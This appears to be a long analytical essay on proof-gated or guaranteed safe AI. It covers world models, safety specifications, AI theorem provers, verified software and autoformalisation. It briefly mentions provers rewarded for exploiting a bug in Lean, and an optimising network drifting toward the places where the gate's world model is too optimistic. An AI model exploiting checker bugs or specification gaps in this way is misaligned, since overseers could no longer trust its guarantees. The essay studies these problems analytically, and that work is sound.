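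Most of those lines, 1,865 of them, made up the safety specification, as Appel and colleagues used the term, rather than the proof checker. They warned that an accurate checker "does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". Only 105 lines of the safety specification defined a safe program, while 1,465 described the processor's instructions and what they do. In the vocabulary of guaranteed safe AI, the 105 lines are the specification and the 1,465 are the world model. The world model was about fourteen times as long, even though it covered only one type of computer chip, whose behaviour people had designed. It also left out some instructions. The policy treated these as illegal, so the system was still safe but would refuse some harmless programs.

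Ammann expects the same pattern on a larger scale. As AI takes over more of the proof search, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and people will need better tools to audit them.

People would also write knowledge into an expert system for the tank, but they would write rules for how to run it, such as "if the water is below 70 degrees and the next shift starts within an hour, heat at full power". They would need a rule for each kind of situation, and the heating could only be as good as the rules. MYCIN's prescriptions came from its rules in this way. In the proof-gated version, the network learns how to heat the water, and people write down how the tank behaves and what must not happen.

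Specifying what the gate checks can take far less writing than specifying how to do the task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The network can also improve with more data and computation while the gate stays the same. In support of the ARIA programme, Dalrymple quotes Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason not to hard-code an ontology. The programme set out to build a general language for world models instead.

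Mistakes in the written knowledge also have different effects. MYCIN could give bad advice when a case fell outside its rules. If a gate's world model includes behavior the tank never shows, such as a heat loss lower than any that occurs, the gate rejects some safe settings. If the model leaves out the hot element, the gate approves a setting that overheats the water, even though the proof it checked contains no error.

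## Does more computation help machines find proofs?

Sutton told Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is mostly computation, and Ammann argues that AI tools for verification improve as more processors work in parallel. If they are right, the untrusted half of a proof-gated design can keep improving without anyone writing more knowledge into it. The evidence for this is now very strong in mathematics and good but more limited for software, where most tests have used short programs and specifications that people supplied.

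### SAT solvers

The older evidence comes from SAT solvers, which use no neural networks. A SAT solver takes a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on them. It tries to find an assignment of values that meets every condition, or to prove that none exists. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows.

Suppose a computer maker's parts come with three conditions. An order with part A must include B, an order with A and B must include C, and B and C do not fit in the same cabinet. The solver tries an order that includes A. The first condition makes it add B, the second makes it add C, and the third forbids having B and C together. The solver traces the contradiction back to A and records a new condition that no order may include A. If the catalogue has 100 parts, this condition rules out half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible orders.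 R1 would have needed an expert to notice this and a programmer to write it down.

Solvers that learn from contradictions in this way appeared in the mid-1990s, and chip designers soon relied on them to check circuits. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle the old question of whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but becomes impossible when 7,825 is included. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked.

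In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had improved performance at least as much as better hardware had. People invented those algorithms, but Sutton approves of this kind of human contribution because it improves search in general. The same solver can work on circuits, timetables and number theory.

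Extra speed does little for a solver whose form of reasoning doesn't suit the problem. Twenty-one pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only twenty holes. A person sees this by counting, but most SAT solvers cannot count. They use a kind of logic called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

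### How a learned prover works

Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, has a richer logic in which the pigeon proof is short. But a richer logic also allows far more next steps, so a search needs good guesses about which ones to try. In a learned prover, a language model makes these guesses.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* is even, the prover has to find a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. If the model first tries *k* = *mn*, it has to show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*, which is usually false, so Lean's algebra routine fails and the attempt ends. If it next tries *k* = *m* + *n*, the routine confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which completes the proof.

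The developers then adjust the model's weights to make successful proposals more likely. Nobody has to label either attempt, because Lean has already accepted or rejected it, an automatic check that linguists lacked when they translated sentences into logic.

A checker also lets developers exchange computation for proofs directly. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

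1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 99.996 percent for 1,000. Without a checker, the thousand attempts would include about ten correct proofs and 990 wrong ones, and somebody would have to find the ten. If training on those ten raises the chance per attempt to 10 percent, ten attempts will do about as well as 100 did before.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a podcast episode about the company Harmonic, says that in principle only the computation available for training limits how well such a system performs. This slightly overstates the role of computation. A model that fails at every problem it practises on has no successes to learn from, so developers have to supply easier problems or have the model invent them. The training signal can also be wrong, because training rewards a model for whatever Lean accepts, including a proof that exploits a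 bug in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret machine-checked proofs, mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs.

### From school problems to open problems

In 2021 researchers released miniF2F, a set of 488 school and competition problems written in formal languages. OpenAI's prover GPT-f solved about 29 percent of the half reserved for testing, with eight attempts at each problem. In 2022 a version that had trained on its own successful proofs solved about 37 percent, with up to 64 attempts at each.

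By April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a prover that solved about 62 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, 82 percent with 32 attempts, and 89 percent with 8,192. Going from 32 to 8,192 attempts, a 256-fold increase, added only about seven percentage points. The chance of success clearly varied a lot between problems, and for some it was close to zero. Better training could help much more with those problems than further attempts could.

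PutnamBench, a formal version of a hard American university competition, shows how much training helped. DeepSeek's prover solved about 7 percent of the problems. By June 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover had scored 99.4 percent, compared with 86 percent for a rival from ByteDance.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had brought this approach to wide attention in July 2024. Human experts translated the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations, learned from the ones it could prove, and worked towards a proof of the original. Some problems took it up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

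A year later, *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reported gold-medal performance from a system that combines a search for Lean proofs, a geometry solver, and a model that reasons informally to suggest lemmas (intermediate results) and then formalises them.

Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. Whether this could happen was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, and used roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results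 in Lean.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

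Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart to the P versus NP problem. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. Valiant conjectured that calculating permanents requires a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in *n*, the number of rows.

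Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound, which is roughly

*n* to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3)

for some constant *c*. In a polynomial the exponent would stay fixed, but this one keeps growing with *n*. Both companies supplied Lean versions. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, and it passed three independently built checkers, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports.

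On 24 November OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that you can always get from one corner to any other along a number of edges that grows at most polynomially with the numbers of dimensions and faces. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 to settle the question and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture. OpenAI's 24 November release settled both conjectures.

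The prediction that more computation helps has held up so far, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from computation alone. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used for a proof, and the models and training methods changed at the same time. Axios quotes OpenAI describing the Navier–Stokes model as "significantly more capable" than its flagship at the time, so the 10,000 agents were not the only advantage. SAT solvers also improved through a mixture of more computation and better methods.

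### Ordinary language or Lean?

Formal systems may not be the reason for these results. Harmonic reached gold at the 2025 olympiad working in Lean, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold working in natural language. DeepMind had used Lean the year before and done worse.

The pattern continued with research problems. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones. Hill stresses in *OpenAI cracked an 80-year math problem without a math-specialized model* that the model was general-purpose. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it.

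Some results hardly need a formal proof. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can reverse a function built from polynomials. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the counterexample fitted into one social media post and was easy for other mathematicians to check. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena estimates that only about 45 percent came with any Lean code.

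General models also have informal ways to catch their own mistakes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI published a proof along with a prompt that told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. Using many agents that communicate with each other is a known way to reduce false proofs.

Together, these results look like an example of the bitter lesson in mathematics. People designed Lean's logic, and the first provers had to search within it. Larger general models then learned to reason in ordinary language, as mathematicians do, and overtook them. On this reading, more computation does help machines find proofs, but searching in a formal language may not be the best way to use it.

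I think the bitter lesson is largely right about how machines discover arguments, although the Aristotle system's mixed design also worked. Certifying an argument is a different job. For example, a recent proof shows that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are always enough to cover it. Inc. Russia reports that an experimental system based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the argument, which uses views of the solid from two opposite directions and deals separately with the boundary between them. A different agent then wrote the Lean version, 13,663 lines in 34 files, so the first system did not have to work in Lean.

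Certificates become more necessary as proofs get longer and more numerous. Nobody can read 17 million lines, and Alpöge released no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles and that its final theorem exactly matches the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, which answers much of the worry about bugs in Lean.

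Finding that proof took about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one checker verified it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Checking was therefore thousands of times faster than finding, much as it was for Necula and Lee's packet filters, even though this proof was far longer.

Informal review is weaker partly because reviewers can miss the same errors. Suppose five AI reviewers each miss a certain kind of sign error 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they are copies of one model that fail together, they will all miss it once in five. OpenAI retracted three papers from its October release that contained a sign error. None of them had a Lean version.

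Mathematicians already rely on certificates for work they haven't read. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts has not looked at the proof of the Hirsch result but believes it because it has a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on another certified proof from the October release. Although it was in her own field, she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

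A certificate covers only the statement written in Lean. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for the hardest SAT problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean theorem was weaker than the one in its announcement, and that Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one. Xena found that for about 38 of the October papers, the Lean code does not state the main theorem. However, people can compare a Lean statement with the printed theorem much faster than they can check a proof. For one release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

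A proof-gated design already divides the work this way, and the proposer can search in any language. The sceptic's question is then how much extra work it takes to turn an informal argument into a formal one.

The effort needed to translate informal proofs into formal ones has fallen quickly. Lean hosts lean-eval, a benchmark of hard problems that mostly have a published informal solution, so it largely tests this translation. In June 2026 Aleph led with 32 of 60 problems, ahead of Aristotle with 28. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in September Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The result had 13 million lines. Although a mathematician can wait 11 days for a certificate, that is too slow for a machine that has to act every two seconds.

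### Programs with proofs

Tests of AI-written verified software differ in how much the model is given. In the easiest kind, people supply the program and its specification, and the model only adds what the verifier needs to confirm that the program meets the specification. In a harder kind, the model gets the specification and writes both the program and the proof. Three benchmarks cover these cases.

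DafnyBench (2024) has 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They total about 53,000 lines, or about 68 lines each. The model fills in missing hints for the verifier, such as facts that stay true each time a loop runs. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, published a larger benchmark with 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. VERINA has 189 short programming tasks in Lean.

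| Benchmark | What people supply | What the model writes | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Program and specification | Hints for the verifier | 68% in 2024, 96% about a year later |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Specification | Program and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| VERINA, proof part | Program and specification | Proof or counterexample | 96.8% in December 2025 |

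The gap between Dafny and Lean in the second row is partly due to differences between the tools. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to automatic solvers built around a SAT solver, while Lean users usually have to supply more of the proof themselves. The tasks also differ between languages, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. All these figures are at least a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

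The VERINA score in Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* counts disproofs as well as proofs. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23 by finding a counterexample. So in about one task in eight, the program did not meet the specification people had supplied with it. The prover was useful for finding these mismatches, but it could not determine whether the program or the specification was wrong.

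Industrial projects have moved to larger and more realistic targets. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca, 2026) lists several from autumn 2026. Harmonic used Aristotle to fix bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and to prove a faster version equivalent to the original. The start-up SF-Tensor is formalising the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics chips to prove that programs for them are correct. Theorem, a verification company, worked with Anthropic on open-source software for RISC-V processors. It also proved that a sandbox for AI agents, built on a small teaching operating system, keeps the agents isolated. Another company, AutoResearch, announced that it had verified seven WebAssembly tools down to the machine-code file and its calls to the operating system.

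Earlier projects usually verified a small core or a simplified model. Amazon's access-control language Cedar, for example, has a verified model in Lean, but customers use a separate Rust program, and in 2024 Cedar's developers relied on tests to show that the two agree. Fonseca thinks AI models' "superhuman ability to generate proofs" has made it practical to verify whole programs, at least while AI companies subsidise their use.

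Many of the properties in these projects are easy to state. If the faster arithmetic library has to give the same answers as the old one, the old one serves as the specification. Theorem and Anthropic proved, among other things, that decoding an encoded message returns the original. More computation helps a lot once somebody has such a statement, but less when nobody has thought of the right one. The security firm Runtime Verification describes the April 2026 theft of $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO, in which the contract that released the money did exactly what its designers intended.

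### Exact definitions

The Riemann hypothesis was ready for a machine to prove because people had already defined it. Several hundred volunteers have built Mathlib since 2017. It resembles Cyc in that people spent many years writing definitions in logic so that machines could reason with them. But mathematicians already agreed on what a prime number is, while Cyc's staff had no such agreement about how to describe everyday life, and no kernel could check their entries against the world.

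Even in mathematics, the definitions sometimes take a lot of work. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, and then no proof would exist.

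This kind of protection is much weaker for a safety specification, because leaving something out often makes the specification easier to prove. The tank's first proof, for example, was shorter because the engineers had forgotten the heat stored in the element, and a better prover would only have found the same proof sooner.

Mathematical results can also depend on simplifications that matter in practice. The Hirsch disproof rules out a fast worst-case version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, if the method can only move from corner to corner. Huiberts points out that real implementations don't follow this restriction. They shift the numbers slightly, among other tricks, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

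Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that the skill behind these proofs does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Even if it does, a proof cannot measure how fast a particular tank loses heat. The Navier–Stokes result proves that equations engineers use to predict real fluids can give an infinite speed. Scientific American notes that this is impossible in nature, so in those cases the equations must stop describing the fluid before the speed becomes infinite.

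## Who would write the world models and specifications?

However good machines become at finding proofs, somebody still has to supply the world model and the safety specification. This part of a proof-gated design looks most like the symbolic AI projects that failed. Cyc's staff also described the world in logic, and after four decades they had not reached their goal. Advocates answer that AI can now write most of the model and specification, and that a model can leave out most of the world and still support a true guarantee.

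### Grades of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7. The grades rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by how hard each is to build.

| Level | World model | Who writes it | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and design | Nobody | They can't |
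| 1 | Black-box simulator | Learned from data | By testing its predictions |
| 2 | Learned system that generates probabilistic models of cause and effect | Learned, or written by AI | By testing whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic models of cause and effect | People, AI or both | Experts audit all of it |
| 4 | Model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | People, or AI with extra checks | By checking the proof |
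| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | There is no model to check |

Some simple requirements meet Level 5, though it sounds impossible. For example, a gatekeeper's proof that a command names a sequence on the approved list would hold under any laws of biology. But proving that the machine then makes that sequence requires a model of the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems high, because the engineers in the tank example measured the heat loss rather than deriving it from physics, which puts their model at level 3. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

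| Level | Specification | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system's safety by intuition | Nobody writes it down |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | People or AI |
| 3 | Limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | People |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some concepts | People or AI write the logic; the concepts are learned |
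| 5 | Logic built up from smaller parts | AI, with people auditing every part |
| 6 | Comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | People |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Left open |

The tank's limit of 80 °C and the approved list of DNA sequences are at level 3. People have written specifications like these for decades, and nothing in the history of expert systems counts against them. The comparison with Cyc is much more worrying for levels 6 and 7, where someone would have to write down what counts as harm in general.

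A limited specification is often easy to write because it leaves out part of what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system that lets the thief in still meets the specification.

### A model that leaves things out

Suppose a delivery cart travels along a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second. Its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs one second and half a metre to stop. The specification is that the cart must not touch anyone while it is moving.

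Nobody can predict where each visitor will walk. The engineers' world model assumes only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. While the cart is stopping, someone walking straight at it could cover 2 metres, so if the cart brakes whenever a person comes within 2.5 metres, it will stop before they meet. The guarantee covers every visitor, even though the model has no information about who is about to turn round or stop to read a sign.

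This model is a sound overapproximation as long as people keep to the speed limit, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and also much that never will. It describes people using what Dalrymple and colleagues call nondeterminism. It gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. A probabilistic model might instead assign a one in a thousand chance to a visitor stepping towards the cart. That figure would be wrong as soon as some children discovered that they could make the cart stop, but the speed limit would still hold.

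The guarantee depends on choosing the right limit for how fast people move. If the engineers assume a top speed of 1 metre per second, the cart brakes when someone is 1.5 metres away, and anyone who walks briskly can make the guarantee false, even though the proof contains no mistake. A limit of 5 metres per second covers nearly everyone who runs in a corridor, and the cart brakes at 5.5 metres. A limit of 10 makes the guarantee about as safe as it can be, but the cart brakes at 10.5 metres, and in a busy hospital someone will nearly always be within that distance, so the cart will hardly ever move.

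Doorways are a harder problem, because a moving cart can't brake in time if a person steps out right in front of it. The engineers could put sensors on the doors, have staff keep them shut, or mark out a lane that people may not enter. Each of these lets the cart move again, but adds an assumption that somebody has to keep true.

### How model errors add up

For the cart, a model error occurs when something happens that the model rules out, such as a nurse running at 3 metres per second when the model's limit is 2. In the bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, ε is the maximum chance of such an error at each of *n* steps. The table applies the bound to a system that takes one step per second.

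| Running time | Steps | ε = one in a million | ε = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% | 99.9996% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% | 99.99% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| One year | 31,536,000 | Practically 0% | 96.9% |

In the formula, ε must limit the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. Engineers may know only that each step, taken by itself, has at most a 1 percent chance of an error. Over 70 steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ would then give a 49.5 percent chance of a run without errors. But if no two errors occurred in the same run, the chances of an error would add up to 70 percent, leaving only a 30 percent chance of a run without errors.

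A bigger difficulty is justifying the value of ε. To be 95 percent confident that it is below one in ten thousand, engineers would need about 30,000 independent steps without an error. A 99 percent guarantee for a year, at one step per second, requires an ε of about one in three billion. Showing this by observation would take roughly 300 years, or one year with 300 carts. Validating the world model therefore runs into the same limits of testing that led advocates to proofs. Knowledge of the human body can help by establishing, without 300 years of observation, that people cannot run at 20 metres per second, but no similar knowledge can show that the map includes every doorway.

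The test runs may also be unrepresentative. Even without bad intent, a network that searches for the fastest permitted route will tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic, such as a doorway missing from the map, because the gate lets it go fastest there.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier but does not by itself make a year of operation safer, because thirty daily approvals at 91.7 percent each multiply to the same 7.5 percent as one monthly approval. The breaks between approvals help if somebody uses them to find and correct errors in the model.

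Monitoring the system while it runs can help for the same reason. Hatfield-Dodds, in the later comment on Ammann's post, calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be entirely pointless if one believed there was a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only what follows from the model, so it makes sense to also monitor for signs that the model is wrong.

### World models written by AI

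Ammann cited *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) as early evidence that AI can write world models. In it, GPT-4 writes a Python program that predicts what each action does in a simple game. The agent plays and records the situation before and after every action. If the program gets any recorded step wrong, GPT-4 receives the failures and revises the program, for up to 50 rounds. A separate planner then uses the program to choose actions.

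In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the WorldCoder agent built its model during its first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. An agent that queried a language model for every move solved only about 15 percent of the basic levels. WorldCoder's model cost about $15 to write, and after that the agent could act without using GPT-4 again.

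Sokoban dates from 1982, so GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of it. The games were also unusually easy to model because nothing happened by chance, the agent could see everything, and each situation was a short list of objects with whole-number positions. Tang and colleagues list these as limitations and call the real world "messy and continuous". The published version of their paper adds task-planning problems and shows the agent transferring what it learned between environments.

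When several programs fit the record, WorldCoder also favours one in which the agent can reach its goal. That preference is sensible for exploration, because an agent that assumes a door will open will try it, but it would be dangerous in a safety model. If two programs fit everything observed so far but disagree about whether a valve can stick, a gate should accept a plan only if it is safe under both.

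Researchers have since built many such systems. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one that turns the written rules of a game into a Python simulator and another that represents websites as lists of states and permitted moves. In all of them a language model writes the code and the code makes the predictions, so people can inspect it and run it again with the same result. Another survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), describes these programs as interpretable and verifiable in a way that neural networks can only approximate. This is true of what the program computes, but reading the code cannot show whether the program matches the world. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions work on programs that include probabilities and cover situations the agent can only partly observe, which would remove two of WorldCoder's restrictions.

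The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test because they come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tested an agent that wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against everything the agent had seen, simplified it and used it to plan. The agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with the older GPT-5.4.

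*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a similar agent to find out which of these steps mattered. The first kept only written notes about the rules. The second had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth also had to check it by replaying the recorded game and matching every cell of a 64-by-64 grid. The scores combine how many levels the agent completed with how few actions it used compared with people playing for the first time.

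| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The agent with the checked program did best in every row but used far more computation. Each version played each game only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Rodionov switched to a version of GPT-5.6, the agent with the checked program completed every public level in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest effort setting, the agent with only notes also completed every level. The games were public before the model came out, which may partly explain both results.

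These experiments are good evidence that AI can write accurate models of small, closed worlds and is improving fast, but they are much weaker evidence about safety models. As Rodionov points out, passing the replay shows only that a program agrees with what the agent has already seen. An agent that makes a wrong prediction in a game loses a few moves, then corrects its program and tries again, whereas a model of a chemical plant has to be right about explosions before one has happened.

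An agent could pass the replay by hard-coding parts of the picture that it could not explain, but the checking software reported every such patch as a warning. Warnings like these would be useful outside games too, because the auditors of a safety model would want to know where the AI had fitted the data without finding a rule.

The results also matter for whether companies would use such models. If a strong AI performs almost as well with informal notes, a company has little commercial reason to pay for a program that people can inspect. It would pay for one only if a regulator required it or the company wanted the safety.

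### Do formal statements mean what people intended?

Specifications usually start out in ordinary language, and autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal one. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a model translated about 25 percent of a sample of competition problems perfectly. Three years later, the best general-purpose model tested on VERINA, the benchmark of short programming tasks in Lean, wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strict for about half of the tasks.

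The same models proved fewer than one in twenty VERINA tasks on the first attempt, but by the end of that year Aristotle was solving nearly all of them. Models have surely become better at writing specifications too, but Lean's checks can't be used to train them for this as they can for proofs, because Lean accepts any well-formed specification, even if it describes the wrong behavior.

Mismatches also occur in mathematics. By Xena's figures, about 12 percent of the October OpenAI papers with Lean code do not state their main theorem in that code. Some may have covered only part of the argument on purpose, so this is not strictly an error rate, but a reader who trusted the certificate without reading the statement would have been misled.

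Small error rates matter when a specification is long. If a translator gets each clause right 98 percent of the time, independently, a specification with 50 clauses has a 36 percent chance of being entirely right. At 99.9 percent per clause, the chance is 95 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train translators without human labels. A system translates a mathematical statement into formal language, and a prover tries to prove the result. If the prover succeeds, and the formal statement helps to prove other things as the original did, the system treats the translation as correct. This suits mathematics better than safety, where a wrong specification is often easier to prove than the right one. For example, the intended specification "the cart never touches anyone while it is moving" is hard to prove, but it becomes easy if "moving" is mistranslated as "switched off".

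Their other suggestion, that AI could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree, seems more useful. Suppose one draft forbids the cart to touch anyone while moving and another forbids any contact at all. The AI could ask the hospital what should happen when a visitor walks into a parked cart. Most people can answer that without reading any logic. The method would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it cannot reveal a requirement missing from all the drafts.

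### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it. This is correct, but the move helps if the world model is easier to check than the AI. For example, it is much easier to check how fast people run in a corridor than to check a neural network that steers a cart. A model of the world economy, however, might be as hard to check as the AI itself.

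In the later comment, Hatfield-Dodds goes further and calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be good enough to be useful. This is too strong as a claim about all systems, since the Black-Box Simplex tests used sound approximations and still let simulated robots do their work. The objection is much more convincing for systems that talk to people. Human bodies have a top speed, but nobody knows of a similar limit on what a message can lead someone to do. A sound model of readers would have to allow almost any reaction to almost any text, so the gate would block nearly everything the AI wrote.

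Dickson thinks the problem is more fundamental, because biology and society have no complete set of rules to write down. For society, Dickson gives the example of checking that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. The people writing the world model could not know who would receive an answer or how they would use it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on it. Another commenter objects that engineers do not derive these models from fundamental physics, and that nobody who knew only quantum field theory could work out how water freezes under high pressure. Engineers instead fit their models to measurements, use different simplifications for optical fibres and for friction, and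 build in large margins to suppress whatever they cannot model.

The objection is a serious problem for level 4, where the model needs a proof that connects it to the laws of physics. It is less of a problem for level 3, because a large margin is an informal kind of overapproximation, and engineers have built many safe bridges that way. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

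Ammann's example of a good simplification comes from a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball. The developers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann admits that nobody has proved a limit on the error. A player can miss some shots and still win, so the robot's success is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

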